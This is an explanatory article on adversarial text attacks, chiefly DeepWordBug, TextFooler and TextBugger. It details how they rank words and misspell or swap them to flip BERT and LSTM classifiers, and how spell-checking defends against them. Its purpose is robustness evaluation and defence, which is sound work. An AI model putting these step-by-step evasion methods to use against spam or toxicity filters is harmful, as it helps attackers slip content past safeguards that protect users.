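# Using text attack tools such as DeepWordBug and TextFooler to find failure cases for evaluating language models

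## Text attacks, text classifiers and the reasons for collecting errors

Text attack tools make small changes to a piece of writing until a language model that had classified it correctly gets it wrong. Two widely used tools are DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. Researchers wrote both to show how easily such models fail. Because the tools produce many failures with little effort, people also keep the failures and turn them into test questions, for the same model or for different ones. An error set is a collection of inputs that somebody chose because a model failed on them.

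### What a text classifier returns

Text attacks usually target a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and used it to attack classifiers on several tasks. Most of what follows concerns three of those tasks.

The simplest task is sentiment classification. The input is a sentence from a movie review, about 20 words long on average, and the label is positive or negative. News topic classification has more labels. In the AG's News dataset, each input is the title and description of an article, and the label is World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. In entailment, the input is a pair of sentences, and the label describes the relation between them. If the first sentence is "A man plays guitar on a stage", then "A man is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The stage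 is empty" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" could be true or false (neutral). The standard dataset, SNLI, has 570,000 such pairs, derived from image captions.

The classifiers did well on ordinary test texts. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the strongest available, correctly classified 85.8% of the movie reviews, 94.6% of the news items and 90.7% of the SNLI pairs.

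A classifier normally gives each possible label a confidence score and reports the label with the highest score. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes an example in which a sentiment classifier labelled the review "the acting is amateurish" negative with 63.7% confidence. After DeepWordBug deleted one letter, making the last word "aateurish", the same classifier labelled the review positive with 91.2% confidence. Replacing a word can also reverse the label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier built on BERT that scored "Perfect performance by the actor" as 99% positive. After TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier scored the sentence as 100% negative.

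The first version in each pair is the seed text, an unaltered text with a known correct label. The attacked model is the classifier that the tool queries while it looks for a change. The second version is an adversarial example, an altered text that the attacked model gets wrong although it got the seed text right. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* uses the term more loosely for any input designed to fool a model, including one written from scratch, and calls the altered kind an "adversarial perturbation". The narrow sense is more practical for building error sets because the seed text already has a correct label, and as long as people would still give the altered text that label, it doesn't need a new one.

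### What the attacker can see

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, which distinguishes black-box from white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send texts to the model and see its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internals, especially its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An attacker can use these to compute gradients, which directly measure how strongly each part of the input raises or lowers a score. NIST (2025), the US standards body, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

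Gao and colleagues considered black-box access the more realistic assumption. Their example was Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a message is. It ran on cloud servers, so outsiders could query it but not inspect it. DeepWordBug and TextFooler are both black-box attacks, and Jin and colleagues specify that a query returns the prediction and its confidence scores.

Scores matter because they help show which edits bring the attack closer to changing the label. Suppose an edit to a negative review lowers the negative score from 90% to 70%. The label stays the same, but the drop is evidence that the edit helps, so the attack can build on it. A service that returned only labels would not provide this evidence.

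### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues broke text attacks down into four components that describe nearly all published attacks, though these can look very different from one another.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label. The two are equivalent in binary sentiment classification, where each text has only one wrong label. For a sports article in AG's News, an untargeted attack can stop at any of three wrong topics, while a targeted attack might have to make the model choose Business. Other tasks need other goals, and an attack on a translation system may aim to change every word of the output.

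The transformation takes a text and returns a list of candidate versions, such as every version with one word replaced by a synonym.

Constraints are automatic yes-or-no checks that a candidate must pass. For example, a constraint might cap the number of edited characters, require that a noun's replacement also be a noun, or set a minimum similarity between the altered text and the seed text.

The search method sets the order in which the attack tries candidate texts. It is needed because trying them all is impractical, since a 20-word review with ten possible replacements for each word has 11^20 versions, or roughly 7 × 10^20. The search gets candidates from the transformation, drops those that fail a constraint, queries the attacked model on those it selects, and repeats until the goal function indicates success or the options run out.

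Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the compact version. Let *F* be the attacked model and *x* a seed text that *F* classifies correctly. The attack looks for an altered text *x′* such that

- *G*(*F*, *x′*) is true, where *G* is the goal function (for an untargeted attack, *F*(*x′*) ≠ *F*(*x*)), and
- *C*₁(*x*, *x′*), …, *C*ₙ(*x*, *x′*) are all true, where each *C* is a constraint.

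No human reader appears in this definition. The constraints stand in for one.

A survey by other researchers, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), sorts the literature by the scheme's four parts. It covers only attacks that modify tokens, the words or characters a model treats as units, because these are the most common type. DeepWordBug and TextFooler are both attacks of this type, and the scheme makes it easy to see how they differ.

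| Part | DeepWordBug (character-level) | TextFooler (word-level) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Any wrong label, in classification or entailment |
| Proposed changes | Insert, delete or substitute a character, or swap two neighbours | Replace a word with a near-synonym |
| Constraints | A limit on the number of character edits | Similar word meaning, same part of speech, similar sentence meaning |
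| Search order | Most influential words first | Most influential words first |

DeepWordBug and TextFooler have the same search order and nearly the same goals, but they differ in the changes they propose and rule out. These differences reflect two ideas of what it means for a text to stay "the same". TextAttack's documentation puts character-level attacks under visual similarity, where the altered text should look like the original, and word-level attacks under semantic similarity, where it should mean what the original meant. Some attacks mix the two, and others work on whole sentences, as *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) notes in its overview.

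### The TextAttack toolkit

Morris and colleagues also built TextAttack, a free Python library that assembles attacks from these four components and is the easiest way to run either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. Its authors include Yanjun Qi, who co-wrote DeepWordBug, and Di Jin, TextFooler's first author. The library stores each published attack as a "recipe", a named combination of components that a user can run against a model with a single command. Users can also change one component of a recipe, for example by keeping TextFooler's synonyms but using a different search method.

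The 2020 paper listed 16 recipes, and the current documentation lists 24, including versions for French, Spanish and Chinese. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed that the code had not changed since July 2024. A new version, 0.3.11, appeared in the Python package index in August 2026. TextAttack's developers still describe the library as being in an "alpha" stage. It can now also alter prompts and pass them to a large language model, though most of the recipes are still designed for classifiers.

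Researchers still use DeepWordBug and TextFooler to test language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, used TextAttack to run both attacks against a ModernBERT classifier, then gave the altered texts to GPT-4o to see whether its judgements got worse too.

### Two ways to count success

Papers on attacks report two numbers that are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified seed texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy on all test texts with every successful alteration applied.

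TextAttack's documentation describes a real run of DeepWordBug on 200 reviews. The attacked model was trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. It was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes words in sequence.

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Model already wrong, so no attack | 43 |
| Model right, attack succeeded | 128 |
| Model right, attack failed | 29 |

The model classified 157 of the 200 reviews correctly before the attack, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly classified, an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. The reviews averaged 19 words, and the attack typically changed about three words per review, using about 33 queries per attempt.

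The denominators differ, and that is where the confusion comes from. One formula connects the two numbers:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

After-attack accuracy here is 0.785 × 0.185, or 14.5%, so it depends on both the model's original accuracy and the share of attacks it resists. A model that started at 95% and resisted the same share of attacks would finish at about 17.5%, and would look more robust without being any harder to attack.

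Both numbers also depend on the constraints. A looser rule about what counts as a small change lets more attacks succeed, whatever the model. Each TextAttack recipe sets its constraints differently, so the tool's developers advise against comparing recipes unmodified.

### Why people collect the errors

Some people collect errors because they are concerned about real attackers, such as spammers. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022) notes that spammers had been evading filters for nearly 20 years and that ready-made toolkits have made this much easier. Even a rare failure matters here, because a spammer will look for it and needs only one version of the message to get through. The altered text must still serve the attacker's purpose, and what that requires varies with the attacker. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues contrast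 a plagiarist, whose altered essay has to stay grammatical, with someone distributing pirated PDFs, whose readers know that the file has been tampered with and don't mind.

Other people aren't concerned with attackers and want to know where a model will fail its ordinary users. For them, it matters a great deal how often an input occurs in practice. A sentiment classifier's failure on "spotless performance" is worth fixing if reviewers often write that phrase, but it harms nobody if they never do. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) made an early case for taking this seriously. It granted that adversarial examples expose "blind spots" in a model, but objected that the inputs were unnatural and proposed a way to generate more natural ones.

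A third use is to compare models. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark, uses DeepWordBug for some of its character-level changes and TextFooler for some of its word-level ones, with a single model used to construct the altered texts. Treating models equally matters more for comparison than realism does, but even with equal treatment the ranking can depend on the test. In their TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained one LSTM normally on movie-review sentiment and another partly on DeepWordBug's adversarial examples. The normally trained model was more accurate on unaltered text, at 77.3% against 73.2%, but under attack by DeepWordBug its accuracy fell to 23.5%, compared with 44.7% for the other model.

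These purposes conflict, and papers do not always make clear which one they serve. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asked researchers to be more explicit about their reasons, and distinguished security from other motivations. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, made a similar distinction for text. According to the survey, examples full of invalid words and broken syntax are acceptable for making a model more robust but poorly suited to attacking a real system, because a person or a grammar checker would catch them at once.

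The 128 altered reviews from the run above are useful to someone defending that LSTM against a determined attacker, who can examine each one as a known failure. They are much less useful for predicting how the LSTM will do on next month's reviews, because ordinary reviewers don't query the model 33 times to choose their typos. On its own, the set is also close to useless for ranking the LSTM against another model, because it includes only reviews the LSTM got wrong. The LSTM therefore scores zero on it, and the other model can't do worse.

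## Making misspelling errors with DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug scores each word by estimating how much it contributes to the attacked model's answer, then misspells the highest-scoring words. Gao and colleagues tested it on two datasets in a 2018 workshop paper. An extended version of the paper covered eight datasets and added a fourth scoring method.

### Scoring the words

Suppose a text has *n* words, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *F* is the attacked model's confidence in the correct label. DeepWordBug doesn't use gradients, so it has to hide or cut words and measure how much *F* changes. It offers four scores based on this change.

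| Score | Formula for the word *x*ᵢ |
|---|---|
| Replace-1 | *F*(whole text) − *F*(whole text with *x*ᵢ replaced by an unknown word) |
| Temporal Head | *F*(*x*₁ … *x*ᵢ) − *F*(*x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) |
| Temporal Tail | *F*(*x*ᵢ … *x*ₙ) − *F*(*x*ᵢ₊₁ … *x*ₙ) |
| Combined | Temporal Head + *λ* × Temporal Tail |

Replace-1 measures a word's effect with the rest of the text in place. The temporal scores suit models that process text in order, such as the LSTM. Temporal Head leaves out the text after the word and Temporal Tail leaves out the text before it, so Combined adds the two, with a user-set weight *λ*. The number of queries grows in proportion to text length. For a 40-word news item, Replace-1 needs about 40 queries and Combined about twice as many.

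### Spending the edit budget

DeepWordBug ranks the words by score and makes one small edit to each in order. The user chooses the type of edit. Levenshtein distance measures the size of each edit as the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other.

| Edit | "Artist" becomes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Artsit | 2 |
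| Substitute a random letter | Arxist | 1 |
| Delete a random letter | Artst | 1 |
| Insert a random letter | Articst | 1 |

The loop ends when the total size of the edits reaches a fixed limit. If the text is too short to reach that limit, DeepWordBug edits every word, according to its code page.

DeepWordBug's published editing loop doesn't query the model, so it can't stop early when the predicted label changes, and it returns an altered text even if the label never changes. To collect adversarial examples this way, users have to run the model on the outputs and discard the ones it still classifies correctly.

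As an example with invented confidence values, suppose a sentiment classifier gives "a slow but wonderful film" a 0.90 chance of being positive, and *λ* is 1.

| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| slow | −0.04 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| but | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| wonderful | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
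| film | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For "wonderful", the Temporal Head score compares the model's confidence on "a slow but wonderful" (0.88) with its confidence on "a slow but" (0.35). The Temporal Tail score compares the confidence on "wonderful film" (0.95) with that on "film" (0.52). For Replace-1, hiding the word lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.40.

With a budget of two substitutions, Combined scoring ranks "wonderful" first, and the attack changes it to, say, "wondexful". If the model doesn't recognise the misspelling, its confidence in "positive" drops to 0.40 and the label becomes negative. This is already an adversarial example, but the budget allows one more edit, so the loop also misspells "but" and returns "a slow bxt wondexful film".

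### Why one wrong letter was enough

Many text classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary with a learned list of numbers for each word. All words outside the dictionary shared a single "unknown" entry, so "wondexful" and "wonderfl" were the same input to the model, and neither had any connection to "wonderful". A misspelling therefore removed the word from the model's input, but people could still read it. Gao and colleagues cite psychological research in which swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11%.

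A random misspelling rarely produces another dictionary word. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, and Gao and colleagues estimate that a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. Short words are more likely to turn into other words. For example, one substitution can change "bad" to "bat".

Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit hardly mattered, as expected if every misspelling becomes "unknown". On AG's News, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 88.5% to between 12.3% and 14.8%, depending on which of the four edits they used. Varying the dictionary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference.

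However, a model can treat unknown words as evidence for a particular class. In the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary emails, 70% of unknown words occurred in spam. Misspelling words therefore made an email look more like spam to the model, and the attack worked better on ordinary emails than on spam. After the attack, one ordinary message about a gas pipeline system contained the phrase "east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve", and the LSTM classified it as spam with a score of 1.00. The words "objection", "mapping" and "opposed" in the original message were already missing from the model's dictionary.

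Character-level models read text letter by letter and have no word dictionary, so misspelled words don't become unknown to them. People often choose these models because they should cope better with misspellings. To attack them, DeepWordBug scores individual characters and replaces the most influential ones with spaces, so that "could" becomes "co ld". This breaks the letter patterns the model learned.

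BERT and many later models split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces from a fixed list. "Wondexful" might become "won", "de", "x" and "ful". The model still receives most of the letters, but it loses the familiar unit "wonderful" and gets pieces that may suggest other meanings. The choice of misspelling also matters more, because different misspellings produce different pieces. BERT is still vulnerable to misspellings. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) reports that a single well-chosen character edit per text lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

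### Results on eight datasets

The extended tests covered news topics, encyclopedia categories, question topics, spam and four sets of product and business reviews. On each dataset, Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM that read the text in both directions and a character-level CNN, which detects patterns in short stretches of text. Each attack could make up to 30 edits. They compared DeepWordBug's scores with two baselines, one that edited randomly chosen words or characters and one that used gradients to choose them, which requires white-box access.

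These are the accuracies on AG's News:

| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Random | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gradient | 48.5% | 62.3% |
| Replace-1 | 36.1% | 30.8% |
| Temporal Head | 42.5% | 74.1% |
| Temporal Tail | 21.3% | 58.6% |
| Combined | 24.8% | 60.4% |

With four topics, guessing would give about 25%. Temporal Tail and Combined brought the LSTM down to roughly that level.

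Gao and colleagues report that DeepWordBug cut accuracy across the eight datasets by an average of 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN. These are relative losses, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. They correspond to attack success rates if the texts the model already got wrong stay wrong.

Both averages use the scoring function that did best on each model, Temporal Tail for the LSTM and Replace-1 for the CNN. An attacker who had chosen Combined in advance would have averaged 64% on the LSTM and 30% on the CNN. On the CNN, Temporal Head did no better than random choice, with both at 11%. The CNN's losses averaged 48% but ranged from 20% on Enron to 66% on AG's News.

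The printed loss of 10.13% for the gradient baseline's attack on the LSTM on AG's News is wrong, because a fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5% is a relative loss of 46%. The next row also lists 10.13%, which fits the accuracies in that row, so this looks like a copying mistake. Correcting it raises the gradient baseline's average loss from 16.5% to about 21%, still far below DeepWordBug's.

### How small is a budget of 30?

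AG's News items average only 41 words, and each substitution counts as one edit, so 30 substitutions can misspell about three quarters of the words in a typical item. The AG's News result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of small changes. The share of words the attack can misspell is much lower in longer texts, at roughly 36% for Amazon reviews, 23% for Yelp reviews and 16% for Enron emails. The LSTM still lost 73% of its accuracy on Enron under Temporal Tail, so the attack doesn't depend on misspelling most of a text.

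For the CNN, 30 edits would have changed about 12% of the characters in an average AG's News item, if its 41 words average six characters each, counting the space. The paper reports an average length of 603 characters, which would lower the share to 5%, but that length implies about 15 characters per word, far too many for English.

The random baseline lowered the LSTM's accuracy surprisingly little, from 90.5% to 89.3%. It had the same budget as the ranked attacks, so it should also have misspelt about three quarters of the words in a typical news item. On average, these should have included about 22 of the 30 words that a ranked attack would choose.

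Part of the gap could arise because a ranked attack leaves the 11 or so words that least support the correct topic, while a random attack leaves an ordinary sample that may still indicate it. Even so, it is hard to believe that losing 30 of 41 words lowers a classifier's accuracy by barely one percentage point. In the workshop paper, misspelling 20 random words in film reviews averaging 216 words lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 86.3% to 84.0%, a larger drop from a much smaller share of the text. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a related attack, reports success rates of 0.5% to 2.7% when changing a random 10% of words. The tasks and models differ, so neither comparison is decisive.

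Gao and colleagues treat the weak baseline as evidence that their scoring works and don't discuss how weak it is. The random attack may have made fewer real edits than its budget allowed, for instance by choosing positions in the padding that brings short texts up to a standard length. Checking this guess would require rerunning the experiment. The published code alters a random sample of 2,560 texts by default. If the reported results used that setting, a difference of 1.2 points is about the size of the sampling error.

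Even random misspelling lowered the LSTM's accuracy on Enron from 96.4% to 67.8%, more than the gradient attack did. The link between unknown words and spam probably explains much of this, because misspelling an unimportant word could still push an ordinary email towards the spam label.

Li and colleagues' paper comes closest to an independent test of DeepWordBug. They ran it against ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services, changing 10% of the words in each text. On long film reviews, its success rate ranged from 9.5% to 79.6%, depending on the classifier. This confirms that the attack works on systems its designers didn't build, and with a smaller share of words changed. The test doesn't reproduce the eight-dataset results, because it used different models, texts and limits on edits.

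### The same name, different attacks

Anyone who runs DeepWordBug today will probably use a toolkit such as TextAttack or OpenAttack. TextAttack's recipe differs from the published algorithm in ways that change the resulting errors, and OpenAttack's version differs from both.

| | Published algorithm | TextAttack | OpenAttack defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | One chosen type | Best of all four types | Look-alike characters |
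| Limit | Budget of 30 edits, normally all spent | Up to 30 edits | Up to 5 words |
| Common words such as "the" | Can change | Never change | Can change |
| Check for a wrong label | None | After each changed word | Once, at the end |

The stopping rule matters most. Both the published tests and TextAttack use a budget of 30, but in TextAttack this is a maximum that the attack seldom reaches. In the earlier run on film reviews, the attack typically changed about three words out of 19, whereas the published algorithm with the same budget could have misspelt all 19. In the invented example, TextAttack would have stopped at "a slow but wondexful film". It would not have changed "but" in any case, because it treats "but" as a common word.

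Someone building an error set will usually want TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug, since it makes fewer unnecessary changes. But the success rates from that version aren't comparable with Gao and colleagues' accuracy figures, even on the same model and texts.

In OpenAttack's documented code, the default score, Replace-1, puts the most influential words first, but the other three scores put the least influential words first. Using one of those three could spoil an error set.

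### TextBugger, a mixed variant

TextBugger (Li et al.) combines misspelling with word replacement. With only black-box access, it first finds the sentences that most strongly support the model's answer, then ranks their words by how far the model's confidence falls when each is deleted. For each word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a character that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of word similarities. The deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters unchanged, which helps people read the altered word.

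TextBugger keeps the change that lowers the model's confidence most and stops as soon as the label is wrong. It gives up if a similarity score between the altered text and the seed text drops to 0.8 or below. On the same ten classifiers and long reviews, it succeeded on 65.7% to 100% of texts while changing 1.2% to 8.9% of the words. Li and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to picking the best change, whereas DeepWordBug picks one at random. The comparison also favours TextBugger on the number of words changed, because DeepWordBug had to change the full 10% of words.

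### Correcting the spelling first

An obvious defence is to correct the text before classifying it. Gao and colleagues added a simple autocorrector to an LSTM on AG's News, which raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 82.1% for insertions and from 14.1% to 62.4% for deletions. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word instead of one, accuracy was only 33.7% with the autocorrector, though such words are presumably harder for people to read as well.

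Li and colleagues tested a stronger tool, Microsoft's spelling checker, which uses context. The table gives attack success rates on long film reviews before and after correction.

| Classifier | DeepWordBug | After correction | TextBugger | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 15.9% | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 12.2% | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 15.9% | 100% | 32.2% |
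| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 9.8% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 67.0% | 13.6% | 85.4% | 21.1% |

Spelling correction removed most of the errors from both attacks. An error set full of misspellings may therefore reflect the lack of a spell checker more than how the classifier handles language.

Pruthi and colleagues built a word-recognition model to correct text before it reaches the classifier. They trained it to recover words from text with random deletions, insertions, swaps and keyboard slips, and gave it fallback rules for rare and unseen words. This defence raised the BERT classifier's accuracy to 75%, recovering about two thirds of the drop from 90.3% to 45.8%. It worked better than ready-made spelling checkers or adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked texts).

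A more accurate word recogniser did not always make the classifier harder to fool, because robustness also depended on what Pruthi and colleagues call sensitivity. This is roughly how many different outputs an attacker can get from the recogniser by varying a misspelling. If a recogniser is usually right but its errors vary with the misspelling, the attacker has more chances to find an error that fools the classifier.

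These tools rarely correct a word that is spelt correctly but used in the wrong place. In Li and colleagues' test, the spelling checker reversed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's whole-word replacements, and they suggest that an attacker facing a checker should use more of these replacements.

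## Making word-replacement errors with TextFooler

TextFooler changes a text only by replacing whole words, one at a time, until the attacked model gives a wrong label. Jin and colleagues wanted people to label and understand the altered texts as before, and they criticised misspelling attacks for producing unnatural sentences.

### Ranking the words

TextFooler deletes each word in turn and queries the model on what remains. Let *p* be the model's confidence in the correct label, *X* the seed text and *X*₋ᵢ the same text without its *i*th word. If the model still gives the correct label after the deletion, the word's importance is

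*I*ᵢ = *p*(*X*) − *p*(*X*₋ᵢ)

If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in *q*, the model's confidence in the new, wrong label:

*I*ᵢ = [*p*(*X*) − *p*(*X*₋ᵢ)] + [*q*(*X*₋ᵢ) − *q*(*X*)]

With only two labels, the extra term never changes the order, because a deletion that flips the label has pushed *p* below 50% and so already outranks every deletion that hasn't. With four news topics, the term can change the order. Suppose a model gives an article 50% for Sports and 30% for Business. Deleting one word lowers Sports to 35% but leaves it in first place, so that word scores 0.15. Deleting another word lowers Sports only to 40% but raises Business to 45%, which changes the label. That word scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and ranks higher.

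The released code replaces the word with an "unknown word" marker instead of deleting it, as a user pointed out on GitHub. The person who replied had tried both methods and saw no obvious difference. TextAttack's recipe follows the paper and deletes the word.

After ranking the words, TextFooler removes stop words (common words such as "the" and "when") from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Its stop words also include "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning just by replacing one of these negations.

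### Finding a replacement

TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word and looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. It measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Most word vectors are learned from how words are used, so "good" and "bad", which occur in similar sentences, end up close together. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

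The 50 neighbours then go through three checks:

- The cosine similarity between the old word and the new one must reach a minimum.
- The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one. TextAttack's recipe also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.
- The sentence with the new word must score above a minimum similarity, according to a separate model that compares whole texts.

TextFooler queries the attacked model on the candidates that pass. If any of them change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the seed text and ends the attack. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words. For entailment, TextAttack's recipe edits only the second sentence of each pair.

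Here is an example with invented numbers. A sentiment classifier gives "a funny film with a clever ending" a 0.94 probability of being positive. Deleting "clever" lowers this to 0.62, and deleting "funny" lowers it to 0.70. Deleting any other word barely changes it. TextFooler tries to replace "clever" first because deleting it causes the largest drop.

| Replacement for "clever" | Word similarity | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Chance of positive |
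|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart | 0.81 | Same | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ingenious | 0.74 | Same | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| cunning | 0.66 | Same | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| cleverly | 0.72 | Different | Not tested | Not tested |
| glib | 0.43 | Same | Not tested | Not tested |

TextFooler rejects "cleverly" because it is the wrong part of speech, and "glib" because its word similarity is below the minimum of 0.5. None of the other three candidates changes the label, so TextFooler chooses "cunning", which most reduces the model's confidence in the original label.

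TextFooler then tries replacements for "funny". "Humorous" lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.47 and "laughable" lowers it to 0.21, so either would make the label negative. TextFooler picks "humorous" because that word keeps the sentence closer to the seed text, and returns "a humorous film with a cunning ending", which most readers would still call positive.

The gentler rule applies only to the last replacement. For every earlier word, TextFooler uses the most damaging candidate that passes the checks. It never revisits earlier replacements, so it doesn't test whether "humorous" would have been enough without "cunning".

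### Is the word-similarity threshold 0.7 or 0.5?

Jin and colleagues give the minimum word similarity as 0.7, but TextAttack's recipe uses 0.5 because, according to a comment in its code, the released TextFooler code and some test results both pointed to that value. Morris and colleagues also give 0.5, as does *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), a critical study of four word-replacement attacks. The value used in practice is therefore 0.5, and the published results very probably come from it too.

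A minimum similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two word vectors, while a minimum of 0.5 allows up to 60 degrees. In the invented example, a minimum of 0.7 would have ruled out "cunning", and the attack would have had to use "ingenious", which barely changed the score.

### The sentence check and how it drifts

For the sentence check, TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a vector. The check removes some bad candidates. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the seed text called computer-animated faces "very expressive". TextFooler changed this to "very diction" without the check and to "very affective" with it.

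TextFooler's code made this check much stricter than intended because, according to TextAttack's developers, it left out a division by π. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two vectors in radians. With the intended threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees. The code allowed only angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.878.

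Other design choices weaken the similarity check. TextAttack's recipe compares only a 15-word window around the change and skips the check for shorter texts. The SNLI sentences that TextFooler edits average eight words, so the check doesn't apply to most of them.

TextFooler compares each new version with the version before it, so small changes can add up to a large difference from the seed text. In Jin and colleagues' attack on AG's News, the finished texts had an average similarity of only 0.57 to their seed texts.

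To measure how much this matters, Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers with TextFooler and varied what the sentence-similarity check compared. They used 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, AG's News and Yelp, and included only Yelp reviews under 80 words. All runs with a check used the same minimum similarity.

| Sentence check | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
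| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Against the previous version, as released | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the seed text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

As released, the check stops very few attacks. Comparing with the seed text instead eliminated about 70% of the successful attacks on AG's News and almost half of those on Yelp.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. IMDB and Yelp contain long reviews, Fake News contains whole articles that the model has to label real or fake, and MultiNLI is an entailment dataset with more varied language than SNLI.

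| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
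| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

These figures imply attack success rates of 87% on movie reviews, 85% on IMDB and 96% on SNLI. Older models did even worse under attack. An LSTM's accuracy on movie reviews fell from 80.7% to 3.1%, and a word-level CNN got every IMDB review wrong.

Replacing three words was typically enough to change a model's prediction for a movie review, and one or two were enough for an SNLI pair. In one negative review, the characters were "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed these phrases to "engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged", and the LSTM's prediction switched to positive, though a reader would probably still find the review negative.

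Longer texts needed more changes. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler altered ten words or fewer per IMDB review, but 6.1% of an average 215-word review is about 13 words. On AG's News, it replaced more than a fifth of the words, around nine per item, which is hard to call a slight alteration.

TextFooler made between two and eight queries per word of text. It uses one query per word to rank the words and the rest to test candidate replacements. Against an LSTM on movie reviews, it averaged 126 queries, about four times as many as DeepWordBug in the TextAttack run on reviews of similar length. That is still a manageable number for anyone running the attacked model on their own computer.

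On the Fake News dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model call a genuine article fake and much harder to make it call a fake article genuine. An error set built from this dataset would probably consist mostly of genuine articles. DeepWordBug similarly had more success with ordinary emails than with spam.

### What Jin and colleagues' judges found

Two native English speakers with university-level education checked 100 adversarial examples from each of two tasks.

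| | Movie reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked model | LSTM | BERT |
| Grammar of seed texts (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for seed and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity in meaning (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The movie-review examples that people checked came from the attack on the LSTM, so they did not check the altered reviews that lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT was harder to fool than the LSTM, and TextFooler changed slightly more of each review when attacking it.

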